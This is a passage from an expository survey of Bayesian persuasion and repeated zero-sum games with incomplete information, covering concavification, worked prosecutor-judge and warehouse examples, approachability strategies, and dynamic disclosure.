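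With more than three states, v can't be graphed. If the sender's payoff depends only on the expected state, graphing the payoff against the expected state still shows whether disclosure helps, but it can overstate the gain. Suppose the state is −1, 0 or 1 and the sender earns the square of the receiver's expectation. The concavification is 1 everywhere between −1 and 1, but the sender could earn 1 only if every message made the receiver either certain that the state is −1 or certain that it is 1. If the state is 0 half the time, full disclosure is best and earns 1/2.

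### What the best rule looks like

When the judge acquits under the prosecutor's best rule, the judge is certain that the defendant is innocent. If some of the acquitted defendants were guilty, the prosecutor could change the investigation to expose them, which would add convictions without losing any. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that if the sender's best rule leads the receiver to take an action that the sender likes least in every state, the receiver is certain that the action is right.

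When the judge convicts, by contrast, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If the judge strictly preferred to convict, the prosecutor could incriminate a few more innocent defendants, and the judge would still convict everyone incriminated. With finitely many actions, the receiver is indifferent between two of them at any best posterior that leaves every state possible, unless the sender's payoffs are a knife-edge case. In Forges's example, the best posteriors are 1/4 and 3/4, and the receiver switches actions at both.

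Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car salesman who tells some customers that a car is not for them. This makes the remaining customers more confident that the car suits them. Ideally for the salesman, they become just confident enough to buy, which leaves them with no surplus.

These properties explain why closer interests can reduce communication. Suppose the judge becomes tougher on crime, and so closer to the prosecutor, by convicting at a belief of 0.4. The best posteriors are then 0 and 0.4. The prosecutor incriminates 9/14 of innocent defendants instead of 3/7, and the conviction rate rises to 75%. The judge learns less than before because a larger share of the innocent look guilty. If the threshold falls to 0.3, the judge convicts everyone without an investigation. The prosecutor's payoff rises at each step, and Kamenica and Gentzkow show that greater alignment never lowers it, but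 the amount of information can rise or fall. In the lobbying model, the lobbyist switches from silence to full disclosure when α rises from below 1/2 to above it.

Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, find which changes in the sender's payoff have a predictable effect on disclosure when the payoff depends only on the expected state. Suppose that whenever the straight line between two points on the graph of the old payoff function lies above that graph, the line between the corresponding points on the new graph also lies above the new graph. Then the sender never switches to a strictly less informative rule. This condition holds, for instance, if the sender becomes less risk-averse. With two states, such a change leads to at least as much disclosure. With more states, the new rule may be neither more nor less informative than the old one, unless the original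 payoff function meets a demanding further condition on the shape of its dips. They also find that a change in the prior has no predictable effect except in trivial cases. An analyst will therefore often have to solve the problem again to learn whether a change in the sender's circumstances increases disclosure.

### Why one message is enough when the state is fixed

Suppose now that the receiver acts in every period and always chooses the best action given its current belief. The state never changes, and the receiver learns about it only from the sender's messages. The sender can spread its messages over time and base each one on everything that has happened so far.

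Let p_t be the receiver's belief in period t, and let β_t be the weight of that period in the sender's total payoff, with the weights adding up to 1. The sender's expected payoff is

Σ_t β_t E[v(p_t)] ≤ Σ_t β_t E[cav v(p_t)] ≤ Σ_t β_t cav v(E[p_t]) = cav v(p).

The second inequality follows from applying Jensen's inequality again, separately to each period. The last step holds because the belief is a martingale, so its expected value in every period is the prior. The sender can reach this upper bound by using the best one-period rule to send one message at the start, then staying silent. It earns cav v(p) in every period, so the result holds for long-run averages and for any discount rate.

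If the seller of machines sends a single message at the start, using the rule from the first section, the probability of a sale is 2/3 every week. If the seller instead applies the rule afresh each week, the buyer stops buying permanently after the first "no comment", which reveals that the machine is bad. The probability of a sale is then 2/3 in the first week, 1/2 in the second and 5/12 in the third, and it approaches 1/3, the same as under full disclosure. Delaying the message does not help either, because the seller makes no sales until it sends one.

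Kamenica gives a simpler argument for a receiver that acts only once, after all the messages. Any sequence of messages ends in some distribution of posteriors, and a single message could have produced the same distribution. Neither argument covers a changing state or a receiver that can choose when to act.

Both arguments also need a receiver that updates by Bayes' rule. A judge might, for example, update correctly on incriminating evidence but ignore evidence of innocence. The prosecutor's best investigation leads to a conviction 60% of the time. After a failed investigation, this judge still believes in guilt with probability 0.3, so the prosecutor can run the same kind of investigation again. All the remaining defendants are innocent, and the second round incriminates 3/7 of them, which raises the conviction rate to 77%. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) finds for the general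 problem that several rounds can benefit the sender more than one message. For a single message, concavification still works under some departures from Bayes' rule. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) shows that if the receiver distorts the correct posterior in a known way, the sender can apply the usual test to the payoffs that the distorted beliefs produce.

### When sender and receiver start from different priors

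So far, the sender and the receiver have agreed on the prior. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, let their priors differ but still assume that both understand how the rule works. In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put as much effort as possible into a new project. The project's benefit to the agency may be 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the expected benefit.

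| Benefit | Politician's prior | Bureaucrat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Without a trial of the project, the bureaucrat's effort is 1.7. The politician expects a benefit of only 1.1, so full disclosure would lower average effort to 1.1 by the politician's estimate. A trial that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5 serves the politician better than either full disclosure or no trial. If the benefit is 1.5, effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, the bureaucrat's expected benefit, and therefore effort, rises to (0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) / 0.6, or about 1.83. The politician gives this second result a probability of 0.9, while the bureaucrat gives it only 0.6, so the politician expects average effort of 1.8. With a common prior, the politician could not have gained, because effort is linear in the belief.

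To apply the test, the sender has to know what the receiver will believe whenever the sender itself holds a given belief. Write r(k) for the receiver's prior probability of state k divided by the sender's. Both multiply their priors by the same x(s | k), so if the sender's posterior is q, the receiver's is

q(k) r(k) / Σ_j q(j) r(j),

whatever the rule. The sender can therefore write its payoff as a function of its own belief, concavify that function, and compare the two at its own prior.

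Alonso and Câmara prove that the sender gains from disclosure for almost every pair of priors if the receiver's action equals its expectation of the state, there are at least three states, and the sender's payoff varies smoothly with the action and always responds to it. This is true even if the sender wants to minimize the receiver's payoff, a case in which silence is best under a common prior. Three states matter because they let the sender group states in a way that exploits the difference between the two priors. With two states and a sender that wants a higher action, silence is best if the receiver is initially more optimistic than the sender, and full disclosure is best if the receiver is initially less optimistic.

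These gains are calculated using the sender's own beliefs. The bureaucrat expects average effort to be 1.7 after the trial, and it will be if the bureaucrat's prior is the accurate one.

### When the receiver does not know the rule or breaks ties differently

As the first section explained, the seller of machines gains nothing from a secret rule. In an intermediate case, the receiver can check how often the sender sends each message, but not which states the messages go with. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) calls a rule credible if the sender cannot profit by reassigning messages to states while keeping each message's overall frequency the same. In one of its examples, with a prior of 0.6, a fully committed sender gains from disclosure, but no credible rule does better than silence. To gain, the sender would have to induce two different actions that the receiver takes only when it is unsure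 of the state, and a credible rule can induce at most one such action.

The assumption about ties usually matters much less. If the judge acquits when indifferent, the prosecutor can aim for a posterior of 0.51 instead of 0.5, and the conviction rate falls only from 60% to about 59%. In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) change the example so that the assumption does matter. The prior is now 0.25, and the judge can sentence a convicted defendant to life in prison or to death. The judge is indifferent between the two sentences at every belief, but the prosecutor gets 1 from a life sentence, 0 from an acquittal and −1 from a death sentence. A rule that produces beliefs of 0 and 0.5, each with probability 1/2, gives the prosecutor 0.5 if the judge breaks ties in the prosecutor's favor and −0.5 if the judge breaks them the other way. In the second case, the prosecutor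 does best by staying silent and getting 0, because no extra evidence can make the judge prefer a life sentence to a death sentence.

Lipnowski and colleagues show that the sender's payoff does not depend on how the receiver breaks ties if every action that is best for the receiver at some belief is the only best action at another belief. Almost all problems with finitely many states and actions meet this condition, but the problem with two sentences does not, because neither sentence is ever the judge's only best choice.

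### When the receiver has private information

If the receiver has private information, the sender cannot be sure how the receiver will act at a given belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow's test still works if we average v over the receiver's possible private information, but the best rule may take a different form.

Suppose the prosecutor does not know whether the judge convicts at 0.5 or only at 0.8, and thinks the two equally likely. Then v is 0 below 0.5, 1/2 from 0.5 up to 0.8, and 1 from 0.8 upwards. If the prosecutor aims for a posterior of 0.5, it incriminates 60% of defendants, but only the more lenient judge convicts them, so the expected conviction rate is 30%. If it aims for 0.8, it incriminates 37.5% of defendants and either judge convicts them, so the second rule is better for the prosecutor. Under this rule, the more lenient judge is no longer indifferent when convicting and reaches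 the right verdict 92.5% of the time, compared with 70% when the prosecutor discloses nothing.

*Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Li and colleagues, 2015) studies a receiver that either acts or does nothing. The state lies between 0 and 1, and the receiver acts if the expected state is at least its private threshold. If the sender knew that the threshold was 0.7 and every state was equally likely, it would reveal only whether the state was above 0.4. States above 0.4 average 0.7, so the receiver would act 60% of the time and gain nothing from the information.

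When the sender does not know the receiver's threshold, a message that makes the expected state m persuades every receiver whose threshold is at most m. If the sender cares only about whether the receiver acts, its payoff at m is the share of thresholds up to m. This function is convex where thresholds become more common as m rises, and concave where they become rarer. For most distributions economists use, it is convex at first and then concave. The best rule then reveals the exact state if it is below some cutoff, and otherwise reveals only that it is above the cutoff. Kolotilin and colleagues compare this to a rating system with several informative low grades and one broad high grade. Receivers gain from this because the low grades help them avoid acting when they shouldn't.

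Kolotilin and colleagues prove that, in their model, the sender never does better by asking the receiver for its threshold and tailoring the message to the answer. The receiver would report whatever threshold got it the most useful message, and once the sender allows for this, it can do just as well with one public message for everyone.

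## Disclosing through actions when the opponent's interests are opposed

In the last section, the sender had a separate channel for its messages and the receiver only made a decision. In the games Aumann and Maschler studied, both players act in every period, and the sender's moves are its only messages. The games are zero-sum, so the receiver loses whatever the sender gains. A sender that uses its information also reveals it, so it has to decide how much to use.

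A zero-sum game has a value if one player can guarantee itself a certain amount on average and the other can prevent it from averaging more. Every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value if the players can randomize.

### Three games

Renault explains the problem with the same three examples that Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) use in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*. The state is a or b, each with probability 1/2, and only the sender knows which. In every period the sender chooses a row while the receiver chooses a column, and the tables show what the receiver pays the sender. Both players see the row and the column but not the payment, and both care about the long-run average.

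In the road game, a gang smuggles goods along one of two roads each night, and the police patrol one of them. One road has a side track where the gang can hide, and only the gang knows which. The gang loses 1 if it meets the police on the road without the side track.

| | State a: Left | State a: Right | State b: Left | State b: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

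The gang can take the road with the side track every night and never lose. The police soon learn which road it is, but the knowledge is useless to them. If the gang ignored what it knew, its best strategy would be to toss a coin each night, and it would lose 1/4 a night on average.

In the warehouse game, the gang raids one of two warehouses each night, and the police guard one of them. One warehouse always holds valuable goods and the other is always empty. The gang earns 1 if it raids the full warehouse while the police guard the other. The police find out where the gang broke in, but not whether it took anything.

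| | State a: Left | State a: Right | State b: Left | State b: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the gang raids the full warehouse every night, the police guard it from the second night on, and the gang earns nothing more. The gang does better if it ignores what it knows and picks a warehouse by coin toss each night, because the police then learn nothing. It goes to the full warehouse half the time and finds it unguarded half of those times, so it earns 1/4 a night.

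In the betting game, the receiver chooses one of three columns. Left is a bet that the state is b, and Middle is a bet that it is a. The receiver loses nothing if the bet is correct and 4 if it is wrong. If the receiver plays Right, it loses 2 when the sender's row matches the state (Top in a, Bottom in b) and gains 2 when it doesn't.

| | State a: Left | State a: Middle | State a: Right | State b: Left | State b: Middle | State b: Right |
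|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A sender that always matches the state reveals it, so the receiver bets correctly and loses nothing. A sender that ignores the state matches it only half the time, so the receiver plays Right and again loses nothing on average. But suppose type a chooses Top with probability 3/4, type b chooses it with probability 1/4, and each then repeats its chosen row forever. After Top, the receiver assigns probability 3/4 to state a. On average, it then loses 3 by playing Left, 1 by playing Middle, and 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 1 by playing Right. The same holds after Bottom with the states reversed, so the sender earns at least 1 per period on average.

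| Game | Sender uses its information fully | Sender ignores it | Best long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Warehouse | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Betting | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These results are consistent with the last section, where a sender with completely opposed interests could only send messages and did best to stay silent. Here the sender also has to act. It gains nothing from the receiver's better knowledge itself, but it cannot match its row to the state without revealing some information about the state.

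### The long-run value

Suppose the sender plays the same way whatever its type. The two players might then just as well be playing a single matrix game whose entries are averages over the states,

G(p) = Σ_k p(k) Gᵏ,

where Gᵏ is the payoff matrix in state k. The value of this average game is u(p). Writing p for the probability of state a, we get

- u(p) = −p(1 − p) in the road game,
- u(p) = p(1 − p) in the warehouse game, and
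- u(p) = min{4p, 4(1 − p), |4p − 2|} in the betting game.

The three terms in the last formula are what the receiver pays for Left, Middle and Right when the sender plays the better row.

Aumann and Maschler proved that the value of the long game is cav u(p), the concavification of u at the prior. In the road game, u is convex and lies below 0 except at the two ends, so cav u is 0 everywhere. In the warehouse game, u is concave, so the sender should hide its type completely. In the betting game, u is 0 at beliefs 0, 1/2 and 1 and has peaks of 1 at 1/4 and 3/4. A horizontal line joins the peaks, so cav u(1/2) is 1. Forges observes that halving the payoffs in this game makes u the same function as v in her example of a receiver with four actions.

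The theorem shows that, for any small margin, each player has a single strategy that comes within that margin of cav u(p) in every sufficiently long game, so the players don't need to know exactly when the game will end. A value with this property is called a uniform value.

### What the sender can guarantee

The sender can guarantee u(p) by ignoring its type and playing an optimal mixed action of the average game G(p) in every period. It can guarantee cav u(p), which is at least as high, by first splitting the prior. Write cav u(p) = Σ_s λ_s u(p_s), where the posteriors p_s average to p with weights λ_s. The sender draws s with the probabilities x(s | k) from the splitting lemma, then plays an optimal mixed action of G(p_s) in every period. Even if the receiver knew s, the sender would get at least u(p_s) per period, so averaging over s gives it at least cav u(p).

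The sender doesn't need separate periods to send a message, because its ordinary play reveals enough. The guarantee therefore holds exactly in a game of any length. In the betting game, the draw selects Top or Bottom, and the receiver learns the result from the first move.

### Why the sender cannot get more

For the other half of the proof, fix any strategy for the sender and suppose for now that the receiver knows it. The receiver can then compute its belief p_t before each period and play an optimal mixed action of the average game G(p_t). Against this play, the sender can get more than u(p_t) in that period only to the extent that its move depends on its type.

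That dependence has an exact cost in information. Let σ_k(i) be the probability that type k plays action i next, and let σ̄(i) = Σ_k p(k) σ_k(i) be the probability that the receiver assigns to i. After seeing i, the receiver's belief in state k is p(k) σ_k(i) / σ̄(i). The expected movement of its beliefs, added up over the states, is therefore

Σ_i σ̄(i) Σ_k |p(k) σ_k(i) / σ̄(i) − p(k)| = Σ_k p(k) Σ_i |σ_k(i) − σ̄(i)|.

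The left side measures how much information the sender reveals, and the right side measures how much the sender uses, which is how far each type's behavior differs from the average. In the betting game, type a plays Top with probability 3/4 in the first period and type b with probability 1/4, so the average is 1/2. Each type differs from the average by 1/4 on each row, so the right side is 1/2. The belief in each state moves by 1/4, so the left side is also 1/2.

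If M is the largest absolute payoff in any state, replacing every σ_k by σ̄ changes the sender's expected payoff by at most M times the right side. The sender's payoff in the period is therefore at most

u(p_t) + M × (expected movement of beliefs in that period).

Now average over T periods. The expected value of u(p_t) is at most cav u(p), by Jensen's inequality and the martingale property. The movement term shrinks because of the bound from the section on beliefs, by which the average movement per period is at most Σ_k √(p(k)(1 − p(k))) / √T. Together with the sender's guarantee, this gives

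cav u(p) ≤ v_T(p) ≤ cav u(p) + M Σ_k √(p(k)(1 − p(k))) / √T,

where v_T(p) is the value of the T-period game. With two equally likely states the sum is 1, so the error is at most M/√T.

| Game | Long-run value | Range for T = 100 | Range for T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse (M = 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.26 |
| Betting (M = 4) | 1 | 1 to 1.4 | 1 to 1.04 |

The T-period game has a value, v_T(p), so the receiver has a strategy that holds the sender to at most v_T(p) even without knowing the sender's strategy, as we assumed earlier. In the infinitely repeated game, the receiver can play this strategy for T periods, forget everything, and start again. This holds the sender's long-run average payoff to at most v_T(p), which is as close to cav u(p) as the receiver likes if T is large enough. Since the sender can guarantee cav u(p), that is the value of the infinitely repeated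 game.

With many states, the error bound above can be too loose to be useful. With 1,024 equally likely states and 100 periods, the bound is about 3.2M, although no two payoffs differ by more than 2M. Neyman uses the tighter limit on belief movement to replace this bound with M√(2 ln d / T), where d is the number of states. The new bound is about 0.37M in this example.

### How the receiver protects itself without knowing the sender's strategy

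Forgetting everything every T periods is a clumsy defense, and the receiver would have to solve a large game before using it. Approachability theory, which David Blackwell published in 1956, offers a more practical method. Elon Kohlberg showed in 1975 that this method gives the receiver an optimal strategy.

The receiver does not know the state, so it does not know what it is paying. But it sees both players' actions, and it can calculate what it would have paid in each state. It keeps one running average for each. It also sets a target l(k) for each state, using a straight line (a plane, with more states) that touches cav u at the prior and lies nowhere below it:

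Σ_k p(k) l(k) = cav u(p), and Σ_k q(k) l(k) ≥ cav u(q) for every belief q.

If the receiver keeps every running average at or below its target, the sender's expected payoff cannot exceed cav u(p).

The rule for each period is as follows.

1. For each state, find how far the running average is above its target, counting it as 0 if it is below.
2. If there is no excess in any state, play anything.
3. Otherwise, divide the excesses by their sum, treat the result as a belief q, and play an optimal mixed action of the average game G(q).

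The q in the third step puts weight on the states in which the receiver has been paying too much. It is unrelated to the receiver's actual beliefs. Whatever the sender does next, the payments weighted by q are on average at most u(q), which is no more than the targets weighted by q. The next payment therefore tends to pull the averages back towards the targets.

To see how fast this works, let d_t be the distance from the running averages after t periods to the nearest point at which all targets are met. Let R be the greatest possible length of a vector of payments, with one entry per state. Because the expected next payment does not push the averages away from the targets, the expected value of (t d_t)² grows by at most 4R² per period. After t periods, that expected value is at most 4R²t, so the expected value of d_t is at most 2R/√t.

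In the betting game, cav u is flat at the prior, so both targets are 1. If the running averages are 1.5 in state a and 0.5 in state b, only the average in state a exceeds its target, so the receiver plays Middle, for which its payment in state a is 0. If both averages exceed 1 by the same amount, it plays Right. Either row then adds 2 to the receiver's total payments in one state and subtracts 2 in the other. Since R is 4, the expected distance is at most 0.8 after 100 periods and 0.08 after 10,000.

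This strategy limits each type of sender to a payoff of at most 1. The sender's own strategy earns 1 on average across the two types, so when both players use these strategies, each type must earn exactly 1 in the long run. Neither type can gain by choosing Top more or less often than it is supposed to, so the sender needs no commitment here. Forges notes that incentive compatibility holds automatically in this analysis because the aim is to find what the informed player can secure for itself.

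### Short games

In a short game, the receiver has little time to use what it learns, so the sender can earn more than cav u(p). If the warehouse game lasts one period, the gang raids the full warehouse and earns 1/2, twice the long-run value. In a one-period betting game, the sender earns 2 by matching the state, whichever column the receiver plays. This is also twice the long-run value.

With several periods left, the sender has to weigh what it earns now against what its remaining secrecy is worth. Renault gives the recursive formula

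(T + 1) v_{T+1}(p) = max_x min_y [ G(p, x, y) + T Σ_i σ̄(i) v_T(p_i) ],

where x gives the sender's mixed action for each type, y is the receiver's mixed action, G(p, x, y) is the expected payoff in the first period, and p_i is the belief after action i.

Suppose the warehouse game lasts two nights, and the gang goes to the full warehouse with probability s on the first, where s is at least 1/2. It expects to earn s/2, whichever warehouse the police guard. The police then assign probability s to the raided warehouse being the full one. On the last night the gang has no reason to hide what it knows, so it goes to the full warehouse, and the police guard the likelier one. The gang therefore expects to earn 1 − s. Its expected total is 1 − s/2, which is greatest when s = 1/2. The gang should therefore reveal nothing on the first night and use what it knows on the second, which earns it an average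 of 3/8 per night.

The gang can do the same in a game of any length T and average at least 1/4 + 1/(4T). Over 100 nights that is 0.2525, so the last night adds very little. Renault also states that v_T never rises as T increases, so extra periods can reduce the informed player's advantage per period but not increase it.

In some games the advantage fades as slowly as the error bound allows. Shmuel Zamir found one with these payoffs:

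| | State a: Left | State a: Right | State b: Left | State b: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Here u is 0 at every belief, so the long-run value is 0. But the sender can lean slightly towards Top in state a and towards Bottom in state b, by an amount proportional to 1/√T. It then earns an amount of that order in every period, and the receiver still hasn't fully learned the state when the game ends. Jean-François Mertens and Zamir showed that √T × v_T(p) approaches the height of the standard normal curve at the point with probability p to its left. For p = 1/2 that height is about 0.4, so the sender earns about 0.04 per period over 100 periods and 0.004 over 10,000.

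### Imperfect monitoring and short-run opponents

If the receiver sees only signals about the sender's actions, the theorem still holds for a patient receiver, but u needs a new definition. The sender's play is nonrevealing if it produces the same distribution of signals in every state that the receiver thinks possible, whatever action the receiver takes. Nonrevealing play may depend on the sender's type, as when the seller in the first section services only bad machines. The new u(p) is the value of the average game when the sender is limited to nonrevealing play. If no such play exists at a belief p, u(p) is minus infinity, and the sender has to split the prior into beliefs at which it does exist. Learning can also be slower. Renault reports that the worst-case gap between v_T and its limit is of order 1/T^(1/3) when the signals do not depend on the state, compared with 1/√T when players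 see each other's actions.

*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) replaces the receiver with a series of short-run players, each of whom plays once. Jean-Pierre Beaud and Sylvain Sorin studied the same question in 2000, and Waizmann gives them full credit. If everyone sees past actions, the long-run payoff is still cav u(p). This follows from the proof above, because a short-run receiver who best responds to the sender's strategy keeps the sender's current payoff at least as low as the receiver in the proof does. Beliefs also move in the same way, because they depend only on the sender's actions.

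Under imperfect monitoring, short-run receivers can do worse, because learning may lower their payoff now and help only their successors. Waizmann's example amounts to the warehouse game with a third column. Suppose the police now find out which warehouse the gang raided only if they hire a detective, which costs them 2 that night whatever the gang does.

| | State a: Left | State a: Right | State a: Detective | State b: Left | State b: Right | State b: Detective |
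|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Officers who serve for one night never hire the detective, because they lose less by choosing either of the other columns. The gang can therefore raid the full warehouse every night without revealing anything. It earns min{p, 1 − p}, which is 1/2 at a prior of 1/2. A police force that cares about the long run can hire the detective on randomly chosen nights. If it does so 1% of the time, it loses at most an extra 0.02 a night, and a gang that always raids the full warehouse would soon reveal which one is full. Against this opponent, the gang's long-run payoff falls back to p(1 − p), which is 1/4 at the same prior.

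The sender's advantage from imperfect monitoring thus depends on whether any receiver has a reason to give up some payoff for information. If the receiver's action doesn't affect what it learns about the sender's action, Waizmann finds that short-run and long-run receivers again hold the sender to the same payoff.

### Other ways to value the long run

The strategies above also work for patient players who discount the future. When the weights on periods never rise over time, as under discounting, the weighted payoff is a weighted average of the plain average payoffs over the first period, the first two periods, the first three, and so on. If the first period's weight is small, almost all the weight in this average falls on long stretches of play, for which the strategies are already nearly optimal. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) extends this to players who do not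 know the weights precisely. In zero-sum stochastic games, where actions also affect the future state, a uniform value ensures that one strategy can be nearly optimal for a range of similar weights.

Some long-run goals are not averages. An investor may care how much profits fluctuate, and a research team may care whether breakthroughs come often enough. Castellon Koltun and colleagues study payoffs that depend on the whole infinite course of play but do not change if we alter play in finitely many periods. They prove that the most the sender can guarantee is still cav u(p), where u is now the value of the infinite game in which nobody knows the state. The sender still needs to reveal information only once, at the start.

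But the receiver may no longer be able to hold the sender to that amount. In one of their examples, the players take turns choosing Left or Right, and the two states are equally likely. The sender's payoff depends on who keeps returning to Left.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver plays Left infinitely often | −1 | 2 |
| Receiver eventually stops playing Left, sender plays it infinitely often | −2 | 1 |
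| Both eventually stop playing Left | 0 | 0 |

The sender can guarantee 1/4 by splitting the receiver's belief in state 1 from 1/2 into 0, with probability 1/4, and 2/3, with probability 3/4. The payoff u is 1 when the belief is 0 and 0 when the belief is 2/3.

Now suppose the receiver must fix its strategy first and the sender knows it. The sender plays Right for a long time in both states, until it can predict almost perfectly whether the receiver will keep returning to Left. If the receiver will, the sender continues with Right and gets −1 or 2, an average of 1/2. If not, the sender continues with Right in state 1 and gets 0, but switches to Left in state 2 and gets at least 1, so the average is again at least 1/2. The receiver therefore cannot hold the sender below 1/2 with any single strategy, and the game has no value.

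If the receiver knew the sender's strategy, it could hold the sender to 1/4 by tracking its own beliefs. When payoffs are long-run averages, approachability means the receiver doesn't need to know the strategy, because it can track payoffs instead. In this example, however, individual periods have no payoffs to track.

### Private information on both sides

Now suppose the receiver also has private information. The sender's type is a or a′, the receiver's is b or b′, and all four combinations are equally likely. Renault gives an example by Mertens and Zamir in which the sender chooses between two rows and the receiver chooses among four columns. Each cell below lists the sender's payoffs for the four columns in order.

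| Types | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, 1, 1, −1 |
| a and b′ | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| a′ and b | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| a′ and b′ | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

Let p be the probability of a and q the probability of b. If neither player uses its information, the average payoffs are (p − q) times 1, −1, 1, −1 for Top and (1 − p − q) times 1, −1, −1, 1 for Bottom. The four columns cover every combination of signs, so one of them makes the sender lose (or at best break even) on both rows. The sender can only choose the row on which it loses less, and so

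u(p, q) = −min{|p − q|, |1 − p − q|}.

The result depends on who finishes revealing information first. Suppose the receiver finishes first, and the sender's belief in b settles at some q. The sender can then split the receiver's belief in a from 1/2 into q and 1 − q, with equal probability. u is 0 at both beliefs, so the sender loses nothing.

Suppose instead that the sender finishes first, and the receiver's belief in a settles at p. The sender then loses min{p, 1 − p} if the receiver reveals its type completely, or |p − 1/2| if the receiver reveals nothing. The sender does best to split the belief into 1/4 and 3/4, where both losses are 1/4.

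Each player would therefore like to wait for the other. In an infinite game there is always time to wait, and neither can force the other to go first. The sender can guarantee at most −1/4, but the receiver can only hold the sender's payoff down to 0, so the infinite game has no value. In general, we get the sender's guarantee by convexifying u in q (taking the largest convex function that lies nowhere above it) and then concavifying the result in p. Reversing the order of these operations gives the receiver's guarantee.

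Every finite version of the game does have a value, because there is a last period and waiting has to end. Mertens and Zamir proved that these values converge as the game gets longer. The limit is the only function f that satisfies both

f = vex_q max{u, f} and f = cav_p min{u, f},

where vex_q means convexifying in q and cav_p means concavifying in p. The players still need to agree on how long the game is. Renault reports that if they have different private information about the number of periods, the value of a long game can be any number between the two guarantees.

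A smaller gap in the sender's knowledge can also rule out a uniform value. Sorin and Zamir constructed a game without one in which the sender knows the state but not the receiver's prior. The sender cannot aim for particular posteriors if it doesn't know where the receiver's beliefs start.

### Computing the strategies

With information on one side, the theorem reduces an infinite game to a calculation with u. Gilpin and Sandholm turned this into an algorithm.

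1. Lay an evenly spaced grid over the possible beliefs.
2. At each grid point, compute u by solving the average matrix game, which is a linear program (a problem of maximizing a linear function under linear constraints).
3. Solve one more linear program to find weights on the grid points that average to the prior and give the highest weighted average of u.
4. Use the splitting lemma to turn those weights into the sender's rule.

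In the betting game, a grid with a spacing of 1/4 is enough. At the five grid points, u is 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. From a prior of 1/2, the last linear program puts weight 1/2 on each of the beliefs 1/4 and 3/4 and returns a value of 1.

For a fixed number of states, the running time grows only polynomially in the number of actions and in the precision of the grid. Adding states increases it much more. With a spacing of 0.01, two states need 101 grid points, while five states need about 4.6 million. Gilpin and Sandholm compute an approximation because Aumann and Maschler found a game whose only optimal strategy for the sender uses irrational probabilities, which no linear program with rational data could produce. For the receiver, Gilpin and Sandholm use the approachability strategy, which requires solving one small linear program per period.

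Games with a fixed end are harder, since the best amount to reveal can change from period to period, and harder still when the players also move through space, as in pursuit. According to *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2025), the informed player in such games may have to shift its opponent's beliefs at several points, not only at the start. In *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player*, Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2026) use an earlier result that this player never needs to randomize among more actions at a time than it has types, which reduces the game to a tree with few branches. An outer loop adjusts the probability that each type takes each branch, and an inner loop finds the best movements given the resulting beliefs. In a ten-step game with linear motion and quadratic costs, the program recomputes the informed player's strategy about ten times a second,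 fast enough to correct for random disturbances during play.

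## Timing disclosure when the state changes or the opponent can wait

In the section on testing disclosure, one message at the start was enough because the state was fixed and the receiver thought only about the current period. When the state changes, the receiver's information goes out of date, and the sender has to keep deciding how much more to disclose. If the receiver looks ahead, the messages it expects later affect what it does now, so the sender can use them to reward it or make it wait.

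### Planning messages about a changing state

Suppose the seller of machines gets a new batch every week. After a good batch, the next one is good with probability 0.65, and after a bad batch, it is good with probability 0.15. Quality then follows a Markov chain, meaning that next week's probabilities depend only on this week's quality. In the long run, 30% of batches are good. The buyer still buys if they believe the batch is good with probability 0.5 or more, and still learns about quality only from the seller.

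If the buyer's belief is q after this week's message, its belief at the start of next week is

φ(q) = 0.65q + 0.15(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.5(q − 0.3).

In other words, the belief moves halfway back towards 0.3 each week, whatever the seller has said.

Renault, Solan and Vieille (2014), in *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision*, turn this kind of problem into a decision problem in which the sender needs to track only the receiver's belief. Each period has three steps.

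1. The sender splits the current belief p into posteriors p_s with probabilities λ_s. By the splitting lemma, it can choose any posteriors that average to p.
2. The receiver acts on its posterior, and the sender collects v(p_s).
3. The belief drifts to φ(p_s), where the next period begins.

Let δ be the sender's discount factor, the weight of next period's payoff relative to this period's. If V(p) is the most the sender can get from belief p onwards, with the weights on all periods adding up to 1, then

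V(p) = max Σ_s λ_s [(1 − δ) v(p_s) + δ V(φ(p_s))],

where the maximum is over all splits of p. The sender therefore concavifies a new function, which adds the value of the belief it leaves for tomorrow to today's payoff. To solve the equation, we can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, since each round multiplies the largest error by at most δ.

V is concave, for the same reason as in the one-period problem. Releasing information today therefore never raises the sender's expected payoff from later periods, so it is worth doing only if it raises today's payoff. If the sender cares only about whether the receiver acts, it can stay silent whenever the receiver is already willing to act, because it can release the same information tomorrow.

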